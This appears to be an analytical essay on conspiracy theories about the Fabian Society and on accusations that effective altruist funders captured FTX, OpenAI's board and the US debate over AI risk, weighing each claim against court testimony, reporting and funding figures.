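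Online versions go much further. Singh found sites that linked the Society to the Illuminati, an eighteenth-century Bavarian secret society, or claimed it was plotting world government with the royal family. Even the world-government story has a few true premises. Leonard Woolf wrote *International Government* for the Fabians in 1916, and Wells published a plea for a world state, *The Open Conspiracy*, in 1928. Both books were on public sale, and Wells had left the Society twenty years before he wrote his.

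Some versions are openly antisemitic. Truth or Fiction's *What Is the Fabian Society?* quotes a 2013 white supremacist post that accused the Fabians of working to create a Jewish "master-race". The fact-checkers concluded that the story Carson told was "just another antisemitic trope". That goes too far, because Carson did not mention Jews in the remarks they quoted, and blaming socialists for an accusation can be baseless without being antisemitic. But the idea that a patient, hidden group is behind unrelated events owes a good deal to writers like Webster, whether or not Carson knew it.

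### Critics who knew the Society

Wells, who had joined in 1903, thought the Society's main problem was weakness. In February 1906 he read members a paper called *Faults of the Fabian*, complaining that the Society was small, needlessly poor and still half a drawing-room club. He told them to look at their little hall and stall of tracts, then go out into the Strand and look at the crowds and buildings of the world they proposed to change. He also pointed out that, despite the talk of striking hard, Fabius never did.

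Wells wanted a mass movement, but Shaw and the Webbs defeated him, and he left in 1908. That year, in *New Worlds for Old*, he made the harsher complaint that Fabian methods had turned socialism from an open revolution into a plot, with power passing quietly from elected representatives to officials. This is close to what the conspiracy theorists say, but Wells was describing methods he had watched people argue for in meetings, and he attacked them as undemocratic without inventing any secret orders.

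Marxists had made this criticism before him. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1892 that the Fabians were deeply involved in Liberal intrigues and careerism. *The Fabian Society again* (Smeet, 2026), an article in the Marxist magazine *Socialist Standard*, quotes Engels and adds that the Society still addresses the powerful and makes its gains without the public's knowledge. That objection applies even if every Fabian pamphlet is publicly available, because it concerns whom the Fabians chose to persuade.

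The worst facts about the early Fabians are also public. The Webbs and Shaw supported eugenics, and Shaw ended up defending Stalin. Left Foot Forward (2010), a left-wing blog, defended the Society against Beck and the British blogger Guido Fawkes but admitted that the case against Shaw "seems compelling". Opponents can make a serious moral case against the Society from its own publications, and adding claims about the Illuminati makes that case easier to dismiss.

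Woolf spent decades advising Labour on foreign affairs, but in old age he estimated that he had done at least 150,000 hours of "perfectly useless work", and thought the world would have been the same if he had played ping pong instead. Richards (2014), in *Archives full of life*, considers this a little harsh, and it probably is. Woolf and Shaw were both insiders, but conspiracy theorists strongly prefer Shaw's boasts to Woolf's verdict.

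### Whether the theories did any harm

The conspiracy theories have done no obvious damage to the Society itself. It had 7,136 members in 2019, and later counts range from 6,000 to 8,000, too wide a range to show whether membership has risen or fallen. Labour returned to power in 2024 under a Fabian, Keir Starmer. The Society depends on the Labour Party and a few trade unions, which know it too well to believe that the Illuminati run it. Harvard's economists were just as unmoved in 1960. The Harvard Crimson's *Veritas Study Provokes Amusement, Disinterest* reported that "nobody" in the department was worried about the Veritas Foundation.

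Singh worried that the theories looked convincing because they quoted real books and diaries and went unanswered. Smeet, who opposes the Society, thinks they make the ordinary left look like an alien force that someone will have to remove. Neither had evidence that the theories had changed public opinion. The clearest harm so far has been to Bean, whom a barrister reported to the judicial conduct office for not standing aside from the Epping case.

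## How the FTX collapse and the OpenAI board crisis set off charges of effective altruist capture

In just over a year, effective altruism had two scandals big enough to make most people curious about it, while the Fabians never had one. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and prosecutors soon charged its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, with fraud. He was one of the movement's biggest donors. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the four directors who fired him had worked in the movement.

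Scandals make networks of foundations and research institutes easy to write about. Few newspaper readers would otherwise follow a grant from one to the other, and few editors would expect them to. A scandal provides a culprit and a money trail, often through court records that donors cannot keep private, and sometimes a moment when the network seems to use its power in public. The FTX collapse provided the culprit and the money trail, and the OpenAI crisis seemed to show the network using its power. The timing helped to connect the two stories. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried fifteen days before Altman's dismissal, and a month earlier Politico had reported that funders tied to the movement were paying for AI policy fellows in Congress.

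### Bankman-Fried's money

Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist before he was rich. In 2013, while he was a student at MIT, he met the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who persuaded him to take a well-paid job in finance and give the money away. His trading firm, Alameda Research, was an effective altruist project from its launch in 2017, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*. His co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, had run the Centre, and almost all the early staff were effective altruists. The two founders planned to give half the profits to the movement's causes. Jaan Tallinn, an effective altruist donor who helped create Skype, lent the firm $110 million in the cryptocurrency ether.

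Bankman-Fried started FTX in 2019. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, gave more than $160 million to EA causes in under nine months of 2022. About a fifth of that, $33 million, went to three organisations connected to MacAskill. When FTX failed, the fund's whole team quit. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and two others told grantees they were sorry that they could no longer support them.

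FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, with more than $8 billion of customers' money missing. American bankruptcy law lets an estate reclaim gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed, even from recipients who did nothing wrong. Effective Ventures, the Centre's parent organisation, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, decided to return a $1.25 million grant. Neither repayment is evidence that the charity knew about the fraud.

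The charge of hidden donors best fits FTX's political donations. Bankman-Fried openly gave about $40 million before the 2022 midterms, mostly to Democrats, and after the collapse he told an interviewer that he had secretly given Republicans about as much. Prosecutors alleged that more than $100 million of customers' money went into political donations, some in the names of colleagues. Two of those colleagues pleaded guilty to breaking campaign finance law. Prosecutors dropped the campaign finance charge against Bankman-Fried because of the terms of his extradition from the Bahamas.

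It is harder to say how much of this spending was for effective altruism. Bankman-Fried also wanted favourable rules for cryptocurrency, and much of the money can be explained as ordinary industry lobbying. The clearest exception was Protect Our Future, a super PAC he financed to promote pandemic prevention. It spent more than $10 million on one Democratic primary in Oregon to support Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who had worked on AI policy. The race is a good example for anyone who thinks the movement tried to buy a seat in Congress, though Flynn lost badly despite the spending.

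Bankman-Fried's investment in the AI company Anthropic has remained part of the argument for longer. In April 2022 his companies put about $500 million into Anthropic's $580 million funding round. Anthropic had raised $124 million in its first round the year before, so his companies supplied about 70% of the money from the two rounds. The shares carried no voting rights. The bankruptcy estate sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying FTX's creditors.

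### What the movement's leaders had heard

After the collapse, MacAskill wrote that Bankman-Fried had betrayed his trust. Within days Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reported that people in the movement had doubted him years earlier, and in 2023 TIME published a much fuller account.

In April 2018 four Alameda executives confronted Bankman-Fried. In their planning document, they accused him of "gross negligence", misreporting numbers and lying for his own gain. They offered to buy him out and threatened to leave if he refused. He refused the next day, and they resigned along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. Mac Aulay and others took their complaints to MacAskill, to Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund, and to Holden Karnofsky, who later became co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). At least three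 people warned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019.

Most of TIME's sources were anonymous, and one of those named, the former Alameda engineer Naia Bouscal, was a close friend of Mac Aulay's. Some EA leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of earlier office politics. But TIME also reviewed emails from the period, in which one person complained that MacAskill had dismissed worries about Bankman-Fried as "rumor", so it is very hard to believe that the warnings never reached him. In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter and asked MacAskill whether he would vouch for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

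Nobody who gave these warnings says they foresaw a theft from customers. They could hardly have done so in 2018, since FTX did not exist yet and prosecutors date the fraud from 2019. Effective Ventures hired a law firm to investigate and announced in 2024 that the lawyers had found no evidence that its staff or trustees knew of the fraud, but it published only a summary. The leaders' failure was to keep promoting a man whose honesty several of his closest colleagues had questioned. "If [he] wasn't super wealthy, nobody would have given him another chance," a former colleague of MacAskill's told TIME.

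All this damages the movement's reputation for careful reasoning, but it is poor evidence that the movement had captured any institution. In the FTX affair, influence ran mostly from a donor to the movement. He had gained such standing inside a charitable network that its leaders became reluctant to hear criticism of him.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled its business and had a duty to the organisation's mission of safely building AI that benefits humanity. Several directors had left that year, and Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* lists the six who remained. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy.

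Toner and McCauley were the two with EA backgrounds. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, an EA funder. In 2017 it promised OpenAI a $30 million grant and received a board seat for Karnofsky as part of the arrangement, which it announced publicly at the time. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Toner joined it the same year. McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures in Britain.

Events moved quickly after the board acted:

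- On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit.
- On Sunday night, after talks about Altman's return had failed, the board chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive.
- On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to join them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed their letter too.
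- Late on Tuesday, already Wednesday 22 November on the east coast, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. He was back Good Morning America reported, four days after his removal.

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo kept his. The staff had many reasons to revolt, including loyalty to Altman and concern about a planned sale of employee shares, which the crisis put at risk.

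### The "effective altruist coup"

The board had explained the firing to the public in one vague sentence, so people looked elsewhere for a reason. Fortune (2023) pointed out the following Monday that effective altruism linked the firing to the FTX collapse. The Daily Beast went further and attributed the firing to an ideology that every member of the "coup" seemed to share to some degree, arguing that "none of it makes sense until you understand the motivating force." By this account, believers in AI doom had seized the company to slow it down.

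Altman's camp may have used similar language first. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." This account is second-hand, but if accurate, it would help explain how quickly the word "coup" spread.

The vote count counts against the theory of effective altruist capture. Removing Altman required four votes on the six-member board, and Toner and McCauley had two. Fortune could not say whether Sutskever belonged to the movement. A commenter in the EA Forum thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* noted that D'Angelo had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana, but by that standard a great many Silicon Valley boards would have ties to effective altruism.

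Shear's account also counted against the theory. He said that he had checked before taking the job and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Shear had publicly favoured slowing AI down, so he would have had little reason to hide such a motive.

### What the directors said under oath

The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's removal for OpenAI's new board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board removed Altman because it had lost trust in him, and that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but hastily and without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".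 The new chairman, Bret Taylor, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

OpenAI never released the full report, and it had reason to deny that its products had worried anyone. But it had nothing to gain by clearing Toner and McCauley of an ideological plot, so the summary is fairly strong evidence on that point.

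Toner gave her own account in a podcast interview two months later. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying that the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, had misinformed them about the company's safety procedures, and had lied to other directors to try to force her out. Taylor and fellow director Larry Summers rejected her claims. OpenAI said Altman had held the fund only as a temporary convenience and had no financial interest in it. ChatGPT is probably her weakest example, since the company had expected its release to be minor.

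Sutskever's testimony is the most useful because he helped fire Altman and then helped bring him back. Musk had sued OpenAI, claiming it had betrayed its charitable purpose, and his lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the independent directors' request, most likely D'Angelo's, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He says it "didn't occur" to him to check her claims with the other people they concerned.

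Sutskever also had little contact with Toner or McCauley in 2023. That October, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board. His support for removing her, a few weeks before the board fired Altman, is evidence against the claim that he was part of an effective altruist conspiracy with her.

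The jury in Musk's case heard much the same story in May 2026. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving honesty and resistance to oversight. McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events". Altman testified that trust had broken down but that he had not tried to deceive anyone. The jury decided that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled the board.

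Safety had some bearing on the firing. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying about whether a new model needed a safety review, and two of the four directors who fired him had spent years worrying about dangerous AI. They would probably mind more than most if a chief executive misled them about safety procedures, and they might accept more damage to the business to remove him. Sutskever recalled Toner telling executives, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Her beliefs may well have affected how she judged the risk, but that is very different from firing Altman on behalf of a movement.

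### The call with Anthropic

The best evidence for the coup reading is Sutskever's testimony that, the day after the firing, the board held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would put them in charge of OpenAI. He was "very unhappy" about it, but thought the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner called this false, writing in a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* that she had not arranged the call and that the other directors did not support a merger.

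OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, questioned Sutskever about the personal connections between Toner and Anthropic. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky had helped to found. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, whose brother Dario is its chief executive. These ties are real, and a director with such links should have taken no part in any talks with Anthropic.

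The talks are still weak evidence of a plan. Sutskever said they were "extremely" brief and ended over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. If board members had planned to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, they would presumably have looked into those obstacles before firing Altman. OpenAI had also promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that was close to building human-level AI, and to help it instead, so a merger was a less strange idea for this board than it would have been for most.

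Even on the least charitable view of the decision to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, the effective altruists accused of capturing the company controlled it for less than a week. They had the legal power to dismiss him, but the staff and Microsoft could make the decision impossible to carry out. Both directors with EA backgrounds then left the board. The episode is better evidence that the movement could get people onto an important board than that it could control the company.

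### Both scandals in 2026

In September 2026, while the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism, critics of the movement used both scandals again. Strom (2026) correctly wrote in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, published on the conservative site HotAir, that much of Anthropic's original funding came from a round led by Bankman-Fried. He also called the groups pressing for AI regulation "a clan" whose independence was "entirely made up".

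The word "financial" in Strom's title is accurate for 2022 but for very little after that. Bankman-Fried's shares carried no voting rights, the FTX estate sold them all, and Anthropic has since raised tens of billions of dollars from other investors. If taking his money made a company his instrument, the same would be true of the many other firms he invested in.

The personal overlap is more substantial. It includes the Karnofsky marriage and Avital Balwit, who signed the Future Fund's resignation letter with four others and later became chief of staff to Dario Amodei. A legislator hearing from an AI safety group has good reason to ask whether its funders or leaders own Anthropic shares or have family there. The answer might reveal a conflict of interest, but it would not show that the group's arguments were insincere or that Anthropic wrote them.

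Strom also likened Amodei's lobbying for AI regulation to Bankman-Fried's earlier lobbying for cryptocurrency regulation. A post he reproduced accused Amodei of copying Bankman-Fried to get a "regulatory monopoly". But executives in most industries ask for rules they can accept, and Altman urged Congress to license powerful AI models in 2023. Evidence for the monopoly charge would have to come from the rules themselves, for example if Anthropic had proposed requirements that only it could meet.

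Critics on the left also use Bankman-Fried against effective altruism. Futrelle's *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (2026), in the Nation, treats the administration's story of a globalist plot as a conspiracy theory but argues that the movement's excesses are far worse than its alarm about AI. The lead photograph shows Bankman-Fried, captioned as the movement's "fraud-addled poster boy". One criminal donor is weak evidence about a movement with thousands of others, many of whom have returned to giving at what Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* calls record levels. The leaders who heard the warnings about him and kept him as a friend and funder are a much fairer target, and Strom and Futrelle could both have said more about them.

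## The charge that a few funders manufactured fear of AI

The most important accusation that critics of effective altruism make about AI is that ordinary people fear it because a few rich donors paid to frighten them. These critics allege both that the donors disguised their coordination and that the campaign worked. Sam Bankman-Fried is a convenient example for them, but the accusation does not depend on his dishonesty.

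### The case for it

In 2023 two open letters took the idea that AI could cause human extinction from specialist forums to front pages. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The Center for AI Safety then published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Few people who read about the famous signatories would have known who funded the Center. Over 90% of its money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, according to Techdirt's *2023: The Year of AI Panic*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt.

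Some groups later paid for an audience directly. ControlAI campaigns against building superhuman AI, and all the videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular series SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Of all the funding described here, these sponsorships come closest to manufacturing concern, because hardly anyone had sought out ControlAI's message before it paid to spread it. They were also ordinary advertising if the creators named their sponsor, as American rules require.

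Weiss-Blatt also argues that the movement hid its interest in AI from its own recruits. Her Techdirt article *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* draws on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman and years of forum posts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known theorist of AI catastrophe, wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered to him for getting people involved in "the actual plot". In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported AI risk charities, thought their supporters should be "kind of quiet about it" in public. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, agreed with the movement's priorities but felt that its communication somewhat resembled "a conspiracy or a church".

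These posts are good evidence that some influential people wanted newcomers to hear about malaria before AI, and newcomers had a right to resent it. They don't support Weiss-Blatt's conclusion that the founders planned to mislead people "from day one", because they come from many people over about nine years, and several of the writers were complaining about the practice. They are also hard to reconcile with the charge of manufactured fear, since her own evidence shows that people who worried about AI were still advising each other in 2015 not to talk about it in public.

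### What the totals count

Weiss-Blatt's best-known contribution is her calculation, at the end of 2023, that effective altruist funders had spent half a billion dollars on the "AI existential risk" field since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, with smaller amounts from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, Bankman-Fried's Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. She could work largely from what the funders had published on their websites, whereas ProPublica's reporters had to wait for a tax return to learn who owned one Koch-funded company.

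She later raised the total in a post saved at *Test Information Space*. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative populist group, published much larger figures, which the New York Post reported. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the Post's article and calls it deceptive.

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Weiss-Blatt | Grants to reduce existential risk from AI, 2014 to 2023 |
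| $883 million | Weiss-Blatt | A later summary of the same kind of grants |
| $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion | Weiss-Blatt | The two sums above, each with $665 million added for the Future of Life Institute |
| $5.9 billion | Bull Moose Project | Spending by a network of donors around Coefficient Giving |
| $37.8 billion | Bull Moose Project | Further public pledges |

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Institute the $665 million in 2021. The Institute could spend this money over many years, so adding it to Weiss-Blatt's other figures, which are for grants that funders paid out, overstates how much had reached the field. Buterin's gift also undermines her earlier article, which attributed nearly 90% of the Institute's funds to Elon Musk.

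Even the half-billion-dollar total is a poor measure of spending on propaganda. Weiss-Blatt excluded grants on bias, privacy and jobs, but she included everything aimed at catastrophic risk, and much of that is technical research that the public never sees. The total presumably also includes Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, because Open Philanthropy classed the grant as work on AI risk. That grant would account for about 6% of the total.

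The Bull Moose figures are worse, because 86% of their combined total of $43.7 billion has not been spent yet. By the group's own account, only about $611 million of the remaining $5.9 billion, roughly a tenth, went to candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organisations. The report probably counts all the donors' giving, including Coefficient Giving's grants for causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria nets and farm-animal welfare.

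The charge depends on how much was spent on persuading people, but none of these totals separates that from spending on research. Weiss-Blatt's original estimate averages about $50 million a year for both. That was enough to build an academic field and a set of Washington nonprofits almost from nothing, and her maps usefully show how much of that field depended on one donor. It is much more doubtful that the money was enough to change how a country felt about AI.

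### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, took up Weiss-Blatt's research in November 2025. She had described more than $1 billion in funding for efforts to study or reduce existential risk. Sacks said the money had paid for a global publicity campaign against AI, run by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". As proof, he cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

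The poll is weak evidence that donors made Americans sceptical of AI. The same Ipsos survey put the figure at 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands, so Americans were about as sceptical as people in other rich countries. To blame the donors, Sacks would have to show that they had also changed opinion in the Netherlands, or that Americans had been much keener on AI before the grants began.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. Weiss-Blatt left these concerns out of her total because the funders were paying for something else. She has made much the same point as Adelstein. Reletter's listing of her newsletter, *AI PANIC*, includes an article on how years of extinction warnings had "failed to resonate with the public", and if so, those warnings can't explain why Americans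 distrust AI.

Weiss-Blatt also calls the movement "top down", and on this she is largely right. Funders decided that the field should exist and then looked for people to staff it, though that doesn't make the people they hired insincere. Funders are still recruiting. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, for example, is a public call for founders to start AI safety organisations.

### The September 2026 campaign and the memo

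The charge came close to being government policy in September 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had spoken of the need to "pace" AI development, and chip stocks fell sharply. On 14 September, according to Futrelle, Trump wrote that "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" pleased only China. The same day, according to Scribner, he told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax".

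The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused earlier in the year to let it use the company's AI without restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had responded with a joke about "defective altruism" and accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission. Forlini interprets the wider campaign as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it led to legislation, at a time when AI shares were holding up the stock market. The timing supports this interpretation.

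The following week, a memo by one of Trump's outside political advisers began to circulate in the White House. According to *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), the adviser argued that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to members who worry about the suffering of shellfish. The memo uses the label "the Anthropic knot" for the connections between Amodei, his sister Daniela and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy.

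The family ties are real, but the memo is much less reliable on Amodei's place in the movement. It names him among the people who "built" the network, though Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started it and Amodei denies belonging to it. The adviser also listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds without connecting them to Amodei. Such details encourage readers to dislike certain people, but they don't show whether donors caused anyone's fear of AI.

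The administration soon stopped treating the danger as a hoax. By mid-October its new Super Intelligence Force had commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and loss of control. It chose Emil Michael to set up incident reporting. A month earlier Michael, a Pentagon official, had called the ideology behind AI safety "dystopian" on television. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported both decisions.

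### The opposite charge

Critics on the left have long argued that the same network serves AI companies. In October 2023, Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* presented fellows funded by the movement as a route to policies that favoured Silicon Valley. The following year, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres set out the best-known theory behind this argument. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping belief systems, from transhumanism, the hope of improving humans through technology, to effective altruism and longtermism. In their view, these beliefs descend partly from twentieth-century eugenics and drive the race to build human-level AI. They also argue that people who promise an AI utopia and people who warn of an AI apocalypse belong to the same tradition, and that both exaggerate the technology's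 power.

Gebru and Torres are persuasive about shared origins, since several AI companies did grow out of circles that were worried about AI. But a belief's origins don't determine whether it is true, and their category is so broad that it includes people who are now spending millions of dollars to defeat each other.

The 2026 versions of the charge are blunter. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in the New Republic article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that the Silicon Valley elite embraced effective altruism because it justified their hoarding of wealth. Lennard (2026) complains in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) attributes a similar view to Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging app Signal, and the scholar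 Shoshana Zuboff. In their view, the story of an AI takeover hides the concentration of economic and computing power in a few companies.

The distraction argument is plausible because attention is limited, but supporting it requires evidence that legislators dropped some other measure because they were occupied with the risk of extinction. If the argument is right, AI companies and their allies should also welcome the warnings, but in September many of them objected to them. Huang and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were trying to spread a more optimistic message.

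Some people who take the danger seriously raise a different objection. In November, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to machines. Williams wants "humanists" to lead instead. AI Frontiers, which published the piece, has also published a warning by Dan Hendrycks that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with happy AIs. Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which organized the extinction statement and is, by Weiss-Blatt's figures, one of the grantees most dependent on Open Philanthropy. If that funding had bought his obedience, he would presumably not have written the essay.

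The evidence for close ties is mostly financial, and it is good:

- Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit that gave away about $30 million in 2025, partly to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, invested in two of Anthropic's early funding rounds, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*.
- Coefficient Giving has AI investments of its own, and it has promised future equity from them to buy malaria nets, as Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced.
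- Anthropic has since gone public, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

Before the listing, Pirate Wires (2026) estimated that sales of shares in AI companies could raise well over $100 billion for charity. Much of the money for restraining AI companies will therefore come from people those companies made rich.

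### Where the charges conflict

The two charges attribute opposite aims to the funders. Sacks and Trump describe people trying to hold the AI industry back, while Gyauch-Lewis and Lennard describe a creed and a scare that serve the industry's owners. The critics also disagree about whether fear hurts or helps profits. Trump lost patience when Amodei's remarks drove down chip stocks, but Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, writes of a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic".

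Both charges could still be partly right about the results. A donor might sincerely want strict safety rules and also own shares in the company that can most easily afford to obey them. The rules could slow the whole industry and strengthen that company against smaller rivals. Sacks makes this argument too when he accuses Anthropic of talking about safety to burden its competitors.

The commentator Kevin Bass (2026) made the fullest version of these charges in a long post on X. He argued that Anthropic could not escape a loop in which its growing share value pays for warnings about AI, and the warnings make its models look more powerful. His main example was METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He wrote that METR depends on organisations financed by Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. By his own calculations, the foundation's Anthropic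 stake grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months.

Bass concluded that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", which doesn't follow even if all his figures are right. A foundation that owns Anthropic shares is separate from the company, and METR's staff gain nothing from a rise in the share price unless someone decides to give them more money. Such shareholdings can still create a conflict of interest, so a tester whose backers own shares in a company it tests should always disclose them.

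His figures are also evidence against a scheme to profit from fear. If the stake is worth $7.7 billion, a slowdown that took 20% off Anthropic's value would cost the foundation about $1.5 billion, which equals Weiss-Blatt's highest total for everything the funders had put into AI risk. Funders who campaign for a slowdown are therefore acting against their own financial interests. The figures don't weaken Williams's worry that the funders are too close to the industry to stop it.

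### Secret money in the midterms

Most of the grants in Weiss-Blatt's maps were public, but the network has used money from undisclosed donors in elections. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards, lists "Accountability and Transparency" first among its policy issues. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, the group passed at least $5.5 million to three super PACs, one nonpartisan, one Democratic and one Republican, without naming its donors.

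Public First Action's only named donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million on condition that none of it went to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from other donors. Anthropic's gift could still help the campaigns indirectly, because if it pays for staff and polling, other donors' money is free for the campaigns. Six people, including two Anthropic researchers, gave directly to the super PACs and so had to be named. The largest of these donors, Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000, told Transformer that the use of a 501(c)(4) "seems pretty standard". Public First Action declined to comment on its donors.

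The main super PAC on the other side, Leading the Future, did name its donors, who include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It started with more than $100 million. It also finances its own 501(c)(4), Build American AI, a type of group that generally doesn't have to disclose its donors. The New York Post quoted that group's director, Nathan Leamer, complaining about the "huge ecosystem" pushing AI doom.

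On this narrow point the AI safety side behaved worse. Its defenders can fairly answer that $5.5 million is tiny beside the $1.4 billion of dark money in the 2026 midterms, but a group that demands openness from AI companies has less excuse than most for hiding who pays for its advertisements. Transformer's discovery also counts against the idea of a disciplined propaganda machine, because AI safety donors help to fund the journalism nonprofit that Transformer belongs to.

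Hashim and Irwin found that by October the safety groups had become a major force in election spending, while Leading the Future reported no new donations for the quarter. This spending cannot explain how the fear began, because by 2026, when the super PACs were spending, Americans had been telling pollsters for years that they distrusted AI.

### People the funders did not pay

Open Philanthropy replied to Sacks that AI could greatly speed up science and growth but also brings unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". Its spokesperson described its grants as nonpartisan work to manage those risks. The statement doesn't address how much the funder's money has influenced the debate. Better evidence on that comes from people who issued the same warnings without needing a grant.

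The ideas behind the fear of AI predate the donors. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that could design better machines in 1965, more than four decades before effective altruism existed. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in a 2015 blog post, two years before Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI any money.

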